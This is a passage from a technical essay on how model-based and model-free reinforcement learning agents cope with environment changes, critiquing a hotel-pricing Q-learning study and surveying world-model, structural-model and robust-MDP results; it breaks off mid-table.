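where eᵣ and eₚ are the choice model's largest errors in expected rewards and next-state probabilities. The first two terms are the bias floor, and they follow from the simulation lemma.

In the theorem, the choice model generates both the reward and the next state. The pseudocode for the experiments keeps the real next state, which makes eₚ zero and leaves only the reward term. Shen and Jaillet name transition error as the main source of bias, but that can't be true of the algorithm in the pseudocode. (Another passage describes the experiments as using model-generated next states, so the paper is not consistent here.)

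With the experiments' discount factor of γ = 0.99, overestimating the reward by $60 at every decision adds about $790 to the estimated value over 14 daily decisions, and $6,000 if the decisions continue forever. This error doesn't change the best prices if the model underestimates cancellations equally at every price, but it can lead the hotel to set the wrong prices if, for example, guests who pay more also cancel more often than the model predicts.

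The paper puts the error of its fixed model at about 0.004, one divided by the square root of the number of bookings used to fit it (61,619), and calls the resulting bias negligible. This figure accounts for estimation error but not misspecification.

The last term in the bound, which describes how quickly the agent reaches the floor, is wrong for the step size that the theorem uses. On the nth update of a given Q-value, that step size is 1/n. In the simplest case, with one state, one action and no randomness, the update multiplies the remaining error by

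1 − (1 − γ)/n

After t updates, the error is roughly proportional to t^(−(1−γ)). At γ = 0.99, halving the error takes around 10³⁰ updates, and about 87% of the initial error remains after a million. A rate of t^(−1/2) would leave about 0.1% after a million updates.

The proof incorrectly sums the noise from successive blocks of updates, each twice as long as the one before. A block that starts at update b contributes an amount proportional to b^((1−γ)−1/2). If γ is above ½, this exponent is negative, so the earliest blocks contribute the most, but the proof assumes that the last block does. With the correct sum, the bound on the noise shrinks only as t^(−(1−γ)). The proof also leaves the agent's initial error out of the final rate, although by its own calculation that error shrinks extremely slowly.

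Researchers had known about this problem for decades. Szepesvari's *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* derives an upper bound of t^(−R(1−γ)) for discount factors γ close to 1, where R is the frequency of the least sampled state-action pair divided by that of the most sampled. Even-Dar and Mansour's *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (2003) shows that with a step size of 1/t, the learning time can grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), and gives a simple example. *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance* (2020) gives conditions under which the mean squared error can't fall faster than n^(−2(1−γ)).

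Using the step size 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t) solves the problem. With it, the bound on the expected squared error in *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) falls as log T / T after T updates, the rate Shen and Jaillet wanted. In the one-state example at γ = 0.99, only 1% of the initial error remains after 10,000 updates. The mistake therefore affects how quickly the table approaches its limit but not the bias floor. It also does not directly affect the experiments, which train neural networks with a different update rule.

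### The simulated hotel

Shen and Jaillet fitted their choice model to 61,619 bookings from a hotel chain. The simulated hotel has 26 rooms of six types and can choose among 13 price levels from $450 to $800. The agent observes only how many rooms are left. The choice model also uses competitors' prices and 12 customer features, such as the number of days until arrival, the booking channel and the loyalty tier.

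The simulator generates its customers from a logit model calibrated on the same bookings, so the choice model has the right form in the unshifted tests. The paper acknowledges that this is a favourable setting. No agent set prices for real guests.

The paper leaves unclear how much revenue the choice model has to estimate. It attributes 20% to 40% of revenue to late changes, but it also reports an average prediction error of $2.30, or about 12% of the late component. That would make the late component only about $19, which is very little for rooms that cost at least $450. If the $19 figure is right, better estimates of late revenue could hardly change total revenue by 10%.

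### No detectable difference without a shift

The first experiment compared the two learners at seven points between 10 and 140 training episodes, with 20 independent runs per method. The assisted learner's revenue ranged from 4.2% below the waiting learner's to 3.4% above it, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

This doesn't show that the methods are equally good. The paper states that the 95% confidence intervals lie within ±4% at every point, but one estimate is itself outside that range. At 140 episodes, the reported p-value of 0.60 implies an interval of about −5.5% to +9%. Shen and Jaillet also report that a formal test for equivalence within 5% was inconclusive.

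Neither learner improved much between 10 and 140 episodes. The waiting learner's earnings rose from $10,977 to $11,495, and the assisted learner's rose from $10,848 to $11,716. Under the listed settings, training starts only after an agent has stored 1,000 decisions. If the hotel sets one price a day, an agent would reach that number only in its 72nd episode, so the first four comparisons would be between untrained networks.

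Shen and Jaillet also tested an agent that only plans. Before each decision, it tried every price in 30 simulations with the same choice model and picked the price with the highest average return. It earned $9,045, compared with about $11,700 for the two learners. They take this as evidence that Q-learning adds substantial value beyond planning with the choice model.

But the planner looked only 24 hours ahead, so it ignored most late changes and the benefit of saving a room for a later guest. The learners already earned about 20% more than the planner after 10 episodes, when they could have learned very little. A planner with the same model and a longer horizon might have done much better. The result also comes from only five random seeds, with a standard deviation of $3,323.

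### Customers who dislike unusual prices

In the next experiment, the simulator added a term to each room's utility that the choice model didn't have:

β₂ (price − average price)²

When β₂ is negative, customers become less likely to book as the price moves away from the average in either direction. The table shows each method's mean revenue over 20 runs.

| Strength of the extra term | Waiting learner | Assisted learner | Difference |
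|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,330 | $10,657 | +$327 |
| Mild | $402 | −$36 | −$438 |
| Moderate | −$1,445 | −$1,707 | −$262 |
| Severe | −$2,787 | −$2,969 | −$182 |

Under the mild version, the assisted learner lost all its revenue and the waiting learner, which has no choice model, lost 96%. Most of the assisted learner's loss must therefore have a cause other than a wrong choice model.

The size of the revenue drop is also surprising, because the extra term is zero at the average price. If that price is $625, the middle of the hotel's range, the mild version cuts the odds of a booking at $450 or $800 to about a fifth of their original value but leaves the odds at $625 unchanged. A hotel that charged close to $625 should have kept most of its bookings, so both learners were probably far from the best policy.

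Only the differences between the learners can be evidence of bias from the choice model. These differences shrink as the model gets worse, though one would expect such bias to grow. Given the reported spread between runs, only the $438 difference is statistically significant, at p ≈ 0.02.

### Three kinds of customers outside the logit family

Shen and Jaillet then replaced the simulated customers with three kinds that violate the logit's assumptions more fundamentally.

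The first simulator uses a *nested logit*, which groups similar rooms together and so violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose half of a hotel's visitors book its only room type and half leave. The hotel adds a second, almost identical type that visitors like equally well. An ordinary logit predicts that 67% of visitors will book. With the simulator's correlation setting, a nested logit predicts 57%, because most guests who book the new room would otherwise have booked the old one.

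The second simulator breaks the assumption that there is only one type of customer. Business travellers make up 60% of visitors and leisure travellers 40%, and business travellers are less sensitive to price. In the third, the share of business travellers rises and falls between 20% and 80% over the booking period.

The paper also tests a "doubly robust" variant of its method, which uses the real late revenue for bookings that have settled and the model's average for the rest. The percentages in the table compare each method with the waiting learner.

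| Simulated customers | Waiting learner | Assisted learner | "Doubly robust" variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested logit | $12,950 | $12,646 (−2.34%) | $12,788 (−1.25%) |
| Two fixed types | $13,034 | $12,853 (−1.39%) | $12,683 (−2.69%) |
| Two types, changing mix | $12,839 | $12,504 (−2.61%) | $12,294 (−4.25%) |

The paper concludes that a wrong model form consistently harms the assisted learner. That is plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it. The assisted learner's losses are between $181 and $335, while the reported spread around each mean is about $4,400. If that is the spread between runs, the standard error of a difference is almost $2,000 with ten runs per method. If it is the spread between episodes, the runs may differ much less. But even if the runs varied only as much as in the unaltered quadratic test, the standard error would be about $360, still larger than all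 three losses.

The experiments' results also differ by similar amounts when there is no shift or misspecification, with the assisted learner 3.2% ahead in the quadratic test and 1.0% behind in the shift experiment described below. The assisted learner lost all three out-of-family comparisons, but this would still happen one time in eight if the methods were equally good.

It is also unclear how the wrong choice model would hurt the agent's performance. The three simulators use different formulas for which room a visitor books, but according to the pseudocode, the agent observes the real booking and estimates only later cancellations and changes. A wrong model of room choice would distort the stored reward only if it also distorted those estimates.

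### Using real outcomes once they arrive

The idea behind the "doubly robust" variant is sound. Let m be the model's average late revenue for a booking, and let "settled" be 1 if the real late revenue is known and 0 otherwise. The target is

r_now + m + settled × (r_late − m)

Shen and Jaillet show that if a share p of bookings has settled and the model's average is off by ε, the target is off by (1 − p)ε on average. In the example with $600 rooms, the $60 overestimate falls to $9 once 85% of bookings have settled. In their experiments, p rose from about 5% early in training to about 85% late. At 85%, a 12% error in the estimated late revenue leaves the target with an average error of 1.8% of the late revenue.

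An ordinary doubly robust estimate can still be right when its model is wrong, provided the probabilities for the logged actions are accurate. This target has no such safeguard, so a wrong model leaves it biased until every booking has settled. By then it uses the same data as the waiting learner.

The formula also assumes that whether a booking has settled is unrelated to its outcome, which may not hold for hotels. Suppose 30% of guests cancel, all in the first week, and the hotel can count a booking as kept only after two weeks. After one week, every settled booking is a cancellation worth $0. The model assigns the other 70% an average of $480, so the mean target is $336. This is $84 below the true mean of $420, though the formula predicts that it will be $42 above. Even a model with the correct average of $420 would give a mean target of only $294.

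The paper's formula for the target's variance also contains a mistake. It adds a term, p(1 − p)m², for the random timing of the outcomes. This term should not be there if the model's average is right and timing is unrelated to outcomes, because the correction then averages zero whether or not a booking has settled. Under those conditions, the variance of the late part is p times the variance of the real late revenue.

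In the experiments, the variant did better than the plain assisted learner with nested-logit customers and worse with the other two kinds. Shen and Jaillet suggest that the correction may amplify some types of bias, but the two versions differ by only $142 to $210, which chance could easily explain.

### Gains under demand and competition shifts

In the parameter-shift tests, Shen and Jaillet trained the agents under the original conditions, then measured their revenue after changing either demand or competition. The changes apply to coefficients in the logit, so bookings can change by a much larger or smaller percentage than the coefficient does. In the coat shop, for example, lowering α by 15% would cut the chance of a sale at $100 from 40% to about 27%. The table shows averages over 54 runs per method.

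| Shift | Waiting learner | Assisted learner | Difference | Uncorrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand −50% | −$1,803 | −$1,598 | +11.4% | below 0.001 |
| Demand −15% | $6,029 | $6,780 | +12.4% | below 0.001 |
| Demand +15% | $13,415 | $12,894 | −3.9% | below 0.05 |
| Demand +50% | $24,649 | $26,547 | +7.7% | below 0.01 |
| Competition −30% | $12,189 | $13,457 | +10.4% | below 0.001 |
| Competition −15% | $11,234 | $11,892 | +5.9% | below 0.05 |
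| Competition +15% | $10,917 | $9,866 | −9.6% | below 0.05 |
| Competition +30% | $9,906 | $9,719 | −1.9% | not significant |
| No shift | $11,502 | $11,387 | −1.0% | not significant |

The abstract reports significant gains in "5 of 10 shift scenarios". Two of those ten are the same unshifted baseline, listed once under demand and once under competition, so only eight are shifts. The 11.4% gain is a $205 reduction in a loss.

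The count of five gains is doubtful too. With many comparisons, some will look significant by chance, so the paper uses Holm's correction, which ranks the p-values and sets a stricter limit for the smaller ones. With ten comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/10 = 0.005, the second below 0.05/9, and the fifth below 0.05/6, or about 0.008. The 5.9% gain ranks fifth at best, and the paper marks its p-value as below 0.05 but not below 0.01, so it misses the limit. The 7.7% gain needs a p-value below about 0.007 and may or may not pass. A figure caption gives the count as four.

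The reported effect sizes cast doubt on all of these gains. The paper puts the significant differences at 0.34 to 0.52 standard deviations. With 54 runs per method and the unpaired test that the paper specifies, even a difference of 0.52 gives a p-value of about 0.008. This is above the 0.005 limit that the correction sets for the smallest p-value, so no gain would survive, and the reported effect sizes and p-values can't both be right.

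The paper nevertheless uses its largest gain to estimate that a hotel with annual revenue of $10 million could earn about $1.2 million more during shifts. That estimate is subject to the winner's curse, because the largest of several noisy results tends to overstate the true gain.

### Why would the choice model help after a shift?

If the gains are real, the study doesn't explain them. After training, the assisted agent no longer uses the choice model. Like the waiting agent, it observes how many rooms are left and picks the price with the highest Q-value. During training, the choice model matched the simulated customers, so outcomes drawn from it had nearly the same distribution as the real ones. Both agents were therefore learning essentially the same Q-values, and neither had any information about the coming shift.

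A general tendency to charge lower prices might explain why the assisted agent did better when demand fell, but it does not easily explain why the agent did worse against stronger competition, where lower prices should normally help too. The assisted agent also lost revenue when demand rose by 15% but gained when demand rose by 50%. Shen and Jaillet leave the mechanism behind the losses to future work.

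This also weakens the paper's main contrast, in which the choice model often helps under parameter shifts but hurts when its form is wrong. In the shift experiments, the agents trained for 82 episodes with customers that the model described correctly, and then conditions changed. In the three out-of-family experiments, they trained for 410 episodes with customers that the model described wrongly. The two sets of experiments therefore differ in both when and how the model was wrong.

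Shen and Jaillet attribute the gains to extrapolation. They prove that if the model's reward error is at most ε on the training inputs, then at a distance δ from the nearest training input it is at most

ε + (L_m + L_r) δ

where L_m and L_r limit how quickly the predicted and true rewards can change as the inputs change. For a method without an explicit reward model, they give only the trivial bound R_max, the largest possible reward. They acknowledge that this comparison is idealised, since neural networks may also generalise beyond their training data.

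The proof uses nothing specific to choice models. The same bound holds for any model whose predictions change gradually, including a neural network with bounded weights. A model that predicted the same reward everywhere would have L_m = 0, and so a smaller δ term than a logit. The bound is therefore not evidence that the logit's economic structure improves extrapolation.

The proposition also addresses a different kind of shift from the one in the experiments. It covers new inputs, such as a price or a type of guest missing from the data, while the true reward for any given input stays the same. The experiments changed how customers respond to the same inputs. The paper equates a demand shift of 30% with a distance of about 0.3 between inputs, but changing a coefficient doesn't move the inputs. For example, when the coat shop's customers became twice as sensitive to price, δ was zero at $100,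 a price in the training data, but the frozen logit was still badly wrong there.

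## What carries over when the environment changes

Suppose the shop with the full warehouse still has its original customers, of whom 80% buy at $60, 62% at $80 and 40% at $100. Its best price is $80, which earns $49.60 per customer. Then the city starts charging the shop a tax of $50 per coat. Customers respond to prices as before, so the shop can keep its logit model, subtract the tax from each price and recalculate. The best price is now $100, which earns $20 per customer, compared with $18.60 at $80.

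A Q-learning agent that stores only its Q-values can't recalculate like this. It can't subtract the tax either, because a Q-value doesn't record how many taxed sales it includes. The agent has to sell coats under the new tax to correct its estimates.

A structural model is useful after a change if its form separates what changed from what stayed the same. The fixed part may be a physical law, people's preferences, or the fact that two parts of a system don't affect each other. When prices, goals or rewards change, the agent must then replan but needs no new data. This works only if the part assumed to be fixed did not change and the model is accurate in the states the new policy visits.

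### Customers who respond to the pricing rule

The tax didn't change how customers behaved, but many policy changes do alter behaviour, as the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 in what became known as the *Lucas critique*. Governments were using models fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. But people decide how much to save, work or buy partly by what they expect the government to do, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. The remedy is to model what people want and can do, and derive their behaviour from that.

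Suppose the coat shop charges $100 and considers announcing that tomorrow's price will be $60. According to its demand curve, 40% of customers will pay $100 and 80% will pay $60. It therefore expects to sell to 40% today and another 40% tomorrow, for revenue of $64 per customer instead of $40.

But the customers can plan too. If a second trip costs each of them $20 in time and trouble, anyone who would have paid $100 saves $20 by waiting, so nobody buys today. The 62% who value the coat at $80 or more come back and pay $60. The shop earns $37 per customer, less than it would have earned without the sale.

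A model containing each customer's valuation and the cost of a second trip would have predicted this. The old sales records contain information about the valuations but not about the cost of the trip, because the shop had never given anyone a reason to wait. The valuations might also change. If the shop holds a sale every week, customers may come to think the coat is worth $60.

So whether a parameter is invariant depends on the change. The logit's α and β stayed the same under the tax but not under the announced sale. Calling a model structural doesn't make its parameters invariant, and data from before a change can't confirm that they will stay the same after it.

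### What a model adds to stored experience

After the tax, the shop could also have reused its data without a fitted model, by subtracting $50 from every sale in its log and running Q-learning on the corrected records. Learning repeatedly from stored transitions is called *experience replay*. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) treats replay as a simple model that is exact for everything the agent has seen. A fitted model can therefore improve on replay only by predicting transitions that are missing from the log. A Q-network also generalises to new states, so it isn't obvious why a fitted model should generalise better.

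Their theorem gives one reason. Take a family of possible environments, all deterministic and with the same known rewards, and list the optimal Q-function of each. Observed transitions can shorten this list in two ways:

- A model-based learner discards every environment that contradicts the observations and keeps the Q-functions of the rest.
- A model-free learner keeps every Q-function that satisfies Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) on the observed transitions.

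The model-based list is never longer, and it is sometimes shorter.

Suppose a building has two rooms, each with a lever that opens a door. Both levers work in the same direction, but the agent doesn't know whether that is up or down. The door in the first room leads to an empty cupboard, and the door in the second leads to a prize. The agent pushes the first lever up, and the door opens. A model-based learner now knows how to get the prize. A model-free learner sees only a reward of 0 followed by a state worth 0. Both candidate Q-functions predicted that, so the learner has learned nothing about the second room.

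If the family allows every possible transition in every state, the two lists are identical, because pulling one lever then gives no information about the other. The benefit comes entirely from the restrictions on the family, which the theorem assumes are correct. Young and colleagues note that a fuller theory would also have to cover wrong model families. They cite a 2001 comparison of two classifiers, in which the one that modelled the data more fully did better with few examples but tended to do worse with many if its assumptions were false.

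They also tested the idea with neural networks in a 3-by-3 maze. Every training set contained all possible moves in mazes with one wall. The test mazes had two walls, and the training sets varied in how many moves they included from those mazes. A DQN learned either from the stored moves or from a model's rollouts, which started in stored states. In the table, an agent succeeds if most of its 30 runs choose the right action in every cell.

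| Moves included from the test mazes | Replay | Model, 1-step rollouts | Model, 10-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Those along the path to the goal | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Those from the farthest cell | fails | fails | succeeds |
| None | fails | fails | fails |

In one cell of a test maze, the best move is right, but in every one-wall maze, going up from that cell is better. If the data include only the correct path through the test maze, the replay agent has no record of going up there, so nothing corrects its old preference for that move. The model has learned that walls block movement, and it can simulate going up.

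The last row matters for distribution shift because it shows that this kind of agent can't benefit from a good model of a maze that is absent from the data. The rollouts never start there, so the DQN never trains on that maze. Young and colleagues point out that planning with the model at decision time would help. Knowledge of the dynamics can carry over to a new situation even when the policy trained with it does not.

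In larger experiments, the agents collected their own data. Some of the environments were *factored*, meaning each variable's next value depends on only a few current variables. Agents with suitable learned models beat replay in random mazes, and in a grid where the agent has to switch on a set of buttons, once the problem was complex enough. The simplest model's lead grew with a tenth of the data.

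The opposite happened in an open grid where the agent saw only a separate code for each cell. The model fell further behind replay as the grid grew. Transitions in one cell of this grid can't be used to predict those in another, so the model had to memorise transitions that the replay agent already stored as exact copies.

A model-based agent can do better than a model-free one partly because its model is wrong. In the PanFlute task, the agent has to time its actions so that several signals arrive together. With nine signals, random behaviour succeeds about once in 387 million attempts. In the harder versions, some learned models led to better policies than the true simulator did. The true reward is zero unless every signal arrives, but the models predicted small rewards for near misses, which probably guided the agent towards the solution.

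### Learning four numbers instead of 41,472

When the form of a model is known, there can be far fewer numbers to estimate. Shen, Kuwaranancharoen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Benefits of Leveraging Structural Information in Planning*, simulated a task queue in which an agent decides which of three servers receive a task. The system has 72 states and 8 actions, and so 41,472 transition probabilities, but four numbers determine all of them: the chance that a new task arrives and the chance that each server finishes its current one.

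An agent that knew this needed about 20,000 observations to find the true Q-values, while one that estimated each transition probability separately needed more than 35 million. In a second problem, an agent crossing a 70-cell grid in random wind needed 2,500 observations when three numbers were unknown, 20,000 when eleven were, and 20 million when it estimated every probability separately. Q-learning did about as well as this last approach, so a model without a known form brought little advantage.

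The difference arises because every task a server works on provides information about its speed, whatever the length of the queue. The paper's error bound therefore depends on the number of observations of the least observed parameter, not of the least visited state. The same property should help after a change. If an engineer replaces one server, only one of the four numbers changes, and the agent can learn the new value from short queues and apply it to long ones. The paper doesn't test this, and it assumes throughout that the model's form is correct.

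### World models after a change of colour

For robots and video games, researchers often train a large neural network, called a *world model*, to predict the dynamics. In many of these models, an encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, and a predictor estimates how an action changes those numbers. A planner tests many action sequences in the model and carries out the one predicted to end closest to the goal.

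In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. LeWM and PLDM learn their encoders from the task's own data, while DINO-WM uses a fixed encoder trained on other images. The table shows how often planning succeeded after a single change to the scene.

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
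|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the agent | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Size of the agent | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Shape of the agent | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

Changing only the background colour reduced the success of LeWM and PLDM by almost 90%. The true dynamics carried over completely, since colour does not affect how the block moves. The weak point is probably the encoder, which gave a familiar scene a representation unlike those seen in training. The background would not have affected a model that received the positions of the agent and the block directly.

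In the paper's main Push-T test, with no changes to the environment, the same models succeeded 94%, 78% and 92% of the time. These rates are far above those in the first row of the table, so the table's scores are comparable only with each other. The scores after a change are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 attempts each. At a success rate of 20%, chance alone would then typically move a score by about 6 points. DINO-WM looks stable under most changes, but its score was already low without them.

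Maes and colleagues also checked whether prediction error explains which plans fail. They ran 256 trajectories in each of four settings, ranging from the expert data used for training to random behaviour in scenes where everything varied. Prediction errors rose as the settings became less familiar. But within each setting, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, for both LeWM and PLDM.

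They conclude that unfamiliar inputs, not the size of the prediction error, are the main cause of failure. However, the overlap doesn't rule out model error as the cause. A planner only has to rank action sequences correctly, which it can do even when the model's average error across all its predictions is large. It can also fail when the average error is small, if the model is wrong about the one quantity the ranking depends on.

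### Familiar actions in new combinations

World models can fail even when each element of a new task is familiar from training. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained models on four standard tasks and tested them on eight new ones with the same dynamics. They checked that each position, angle and action in the new tasks lay within the range of the training data, but chose goals that required rare combinations of these.

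In Push-T, for example, an expert who is far from the block always moves towards it. The new task Avoid-T requires the agent to move to a corner without touching the block. The table shows planning success, averaged over three seeds, for three image-based models, including the Sensorimotor World Model (SMWM), and for a predictor that receives the true positions and angles.

| Task | LeWM | SMWM | DINO-WM | True state |
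|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training task) | 85% | 85% | 74% | 93% |
| Avoid-T, no contact | 27% | 85% | 11% | 100% |
| Stack-T, contact | 46% | 32% | 41% | 71% |
| Push-T reversed, contact | 57% | 51% | 42% | 81% |
| Insert-Peg (training task) | 27% | 70% | 35% | 74% |
| Avoid-Peg, no contact | 28% | 74% | 37% | 92% |
| Extract-Peg, contact | 6% | 24% | 11% | 17% |

According to the paper's abstract, current models "consistently exhibit failures" on such recombinations. This is true of these four models on tasks that require contact with an object, but their results vary widely on tasks without contact. SMWM did as well on Avoid-T as on Push-T, perhaps because it is trained to infer the action taken between two successive states.

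The predictor given the true state had no trouble without contact but also did worse with contact, so poor vision can't explain all of the drops in scores. Some of the new tasks may be harder, and because no model trained on them, the scores don't show how much of each drop was avoidable.

Nam and colleagues explain how expert data can produce a model that ignores the agent's actions. Suppose the expert always takes action π(s) in state s. A model can then have no error on the training data even if it predicts the result of π(s) for every action the planner evaluates. The coat shop's records had the same problem when its manager set prices by the weather.

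To check for this, they kept the state fixed, replaced the action and measured how much the prediction changed. Predictions changed less in regions where the expert nearly always took the same action. This is consistent with the explanation, although a small change may be correct.

These experiments also confirm that prediction error is a poor guide to planning success. In a task where the agent moves between two rooms, a model called DriftWorld had only about 1% as much prediction error on a new route as on the training task, but its planning success fell from 90% to 73%.

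### Varied data or known structure?

When experts always do the same thing, one remedy is to make them less predictable. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) replaced some of the experts' actions with random ones in three tasks where several agents have to coordinate. With more random actions, the learned models made smaller errors when predicting the results of policies the experts had not followed. The errors shrank by up to a factor of about 100 when the new policy was adversarial.

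Ghosh and colleagues also gave some models a graph, estimated from the data, of which variables affect which others. Random actions improved both the graphs and the models' predictions, so the two were correlated across 1,240 trained models. At any fixed level of randomness, the correlation disappeared, and a model with no graph did equally well on the same data. The graph helped only when agents saw only part of the environment or moved to a new layout, and a corrupted graph was worse than no graph.

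In these tasks, varied actions mattered more than a description of the structure. That fits the pricing results, where small random price changes corrected the estimated effect of price without a better model of the weather. But the graph shows only which variables matter, while the logit and the queue model also specify how they matter, which is a much stronger restriction.

Nam and colleagues give a condition under which a model can handle new combinations. Suppose each part of the next state depends on only a few inputs. As long as a robot arm isn't touching anything, for example, its next position depends on its current position and the action, but not on where the block is. If every such small set of inputs stays within its training range, and the model has learned each part correctly there, a new overall combination causes no extra difficulty. The total error is at most

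√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_K²)

where ε_k is the largest error in part k over the training range. With three parts, each accurate to 1 mm, the prediction is at most about 1.7 mm off.

Contact makes the condition harder to meet, because the arm's movement then also depends on the block's position and angle. Each type of contact needs its own data, and the model has to distinguish between the types. The condition also assumes that the model has learned the right rule for each part, which expert data alone may not ensure. The condition applies to any model form, and it explains why a learned model had an advantage in the factored environments of Young and colleagues.

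### A heavier robot

The dynamics mostly stayed the same in the tests so far. Zhao (2026) changed the physics of a simulated two-legged walker in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*. The agent plans in a learned model and sees the walker only through images, which look almost the same after the physics change. The agent can score up to 1,000 points per episode.

| Change | Average return |
|---|---|
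| Joint damping doubled | 976 |
| Friction lowered to 0.2 | 935 |
| Motor gear ratio cut to 0.3 | 65 |
| Torso mass doubled | 40 |
| Torso mass tripled | 26 |
| Torso mass five times as large | 27 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 21 |

Some changes barely affected the agent's performance, while others made it fail almost completely. Doubling the mass of the torso stopped the agent from walking, but gravity had to be at least four times as strong before performance fell badly. This is surprising because doubling gravity also doubles the torso's weight, though not its inertia.

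The table doesn't show how much of the loss a better agent could have avoided. With five times the torso mass or a third of the motor power, the walker may be physically unable to walk well. An agent trained from scratch under each condition would have settled this, but Zhao doesn't report one.

### Would a model-free agent have done better?

None of these three shift tests includes a model-free agent. Maes and colleagues compared their world models with goal-conditioned behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions without modelling the environment, but only in unchanged conditions. Cloning succeeded 75% of the time on Push-T, less often than all three world models, and 84% of the time on a task with a cube, more often than two of them. They didn't test cloning with new colours and shapes, so the results don't show whether it would have lost less performance there than the world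 models did.

Maes and colleagues also tested TD-MPC2, which plans using a learned model and a learned value function. Trained on a fixed dataset, it succeeded only 12% of the time on Push-T and 4% on the cube task. They suspect that it chose actions outside the data, where the predictor was wrong, which would be a case of model exploitation.

If neither agent adapts after the environment changes, we have little reason to expect the two to differ in familiar states. Two agents that both found the best policy before the change will act identically after it. This makes the gains that Shen and Jaillet report for hotel pricing hard to explain.

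Any difference has to come from states the agents have rarely or never seen, or from how quickly they relearn. The mazes and the open grid give the most direct comparison on the first point, because the agents used the same learning algorithm and number of transitions per update. The model did better than replay where the environment had structure it could learn, and worse where there was none.

### Building in the laws of physics

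A *physics-informed* model includes known physical laws, as part of its equations or as a penalty on predictions that violate them. The aim is to make predictions reliable outside the range of the training data. A flexible network may not learn these laws on its own. Maes and colleagues cite an analysis in which large sequence models accurately fitted the paths of physical objects without recovering the local laws that produced them.

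Suppose a robot pushes a 2 kg cart that rolls without friction. A push of 10 newtons accelerates it at 5 m/s². If the cart's total mass rises to 6 kg, the same push accelerates it at only 1.67 m/s². This is an in-family shift for a model based on Newton's law, acceleration = force / mass, because only the value of the mass has changed. The robot can use that model to calculate the new mass from a single push and predict the result of any other. A network trained on the empty cart, with no input for mass, keeps predicting 5 m/s² until it gets new data, and training on one new push does little to correct its predictions for stronger or weaker ones.

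Now suppose the cart is empty again but stands on a rough floor, where friction opposes the push with a force of 4 newtons. A push of 10 newtons gives 3 m/s². Newton's law still holds, but the model leaves out friction, so it can fit this result only with a cart mass of 3.3 kg. It then predicts 6 m/s² for a push of 20 newtons, when the true figure is 8, and slow movement for a push of 4 newtons, when the cart would not move.

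Adding a friction term solves the problem if the data are varied enough. Pushes of 10 and 20 newtons are enough to determine both the mass and the friction. If every push is 10 newtons, the data fit a heavy cart on a smooth floor as well as a light cart on a rough one, no matter how many pushes are recorded.

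## Robust planning, monitoring and fallback

A robot that can't tell whether its cart is heavy or its floor is rough could plan for the case that seems more likely or look for a plan that works reasonably well in both. The second approach, *robust planning*, chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return across the environments that the planner considers possible.

### Planning for the worst case

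A problem with states, actions, rewards and next-state probabilities is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. A *robust MDP* replaces the single distribution P(s′ | s, a) with an *uncertainty set* U(s, a), which contains every distribution that the planner wants to guard against. The value of the best robust policy satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [ min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) ( r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ) ]

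where r(s, a, s′) is the reward for moving from s to s′. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, relates the problem to a two-player game, in which an opponent picks the worst probabilities that the set allows.

Suppose the shop with one coat left has offered coats to 400 customers at $80, of whom 62% bought, and to 25 customers at $100, of whom 40% bought. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 57% to 67% at $80 and from about 20% to 60% at $100. If the shop uses these intervals as its uncertainty sets, the two prices are worth:

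| Price | Value at the estimate | Value in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | $75 | $74 |
| $100 | $87 | $71 |

An ordinary planner charges $100 and a robust one charges $80. If the estimates are right, charging $80 earns $12 less on average. If the true chance of a sale at $100 is only 20%, it earns $4 more. Charging $80 is better only if that chance is below about 23%.

The equation assumes that the uncertainty set is *rectangular*, meaning that the worst case for each state and action can be chosen independently of the others. A weaker assumption, *s-rectangularity*, requires independence only between states, so the transition probabilities for different actions in the same state can depend on each other. The best robust policy may then need to be randomized.

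With a rectangular uncertainty set, a planner can start from any values and apply the robust Bellman equation repeatedly, and the error shrinks each time. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that no equation with this property exists for non-rectangular sets. Finding the best robust policy for such sets is NP-hard in general, as Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) explain in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

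Rectangularity can make a planner too pessimistic. Suppose a shop sells coats one week and T-shirts the next, and the season will be either cold or warm. In a cold season it earns $100 from coats and nothing from T-shirts, and in a warm season the reverse, so it earns $100 either way. A rectangular uncertainty set lets the weather vary independently each week, so it includes a warm coat week followed by a cold T-shirt week, in which the shop earns nothing. A robust planner would therefore rent out the premises for $60, even though selling would earn $100 in either season.

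### Sets that are too small or too large

The confidence intervals account for estimation error but not for a change in customers. Suppose the bargain hunters arrive and the chance of a sale falls to 40% at $80 but stays at 40% at $100. The new chance at $80 is outside the shop's interval, so the guarantee of $74 no longer holds. The robust price of $80 is now worth $70, while the ordinary planner's price of $100 is still worth $87. Robust planning makes the shop worse off here because the set allows for a large error at the wrong price.

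Making the set larger also has a drawback. The table shows what happens if the shop starts from the original estimates of 80%, 62% and 40% for its three prices and allows the same error in each.

| Allowed error | Robust price | Guaranteed value | Value if the estimates are right |
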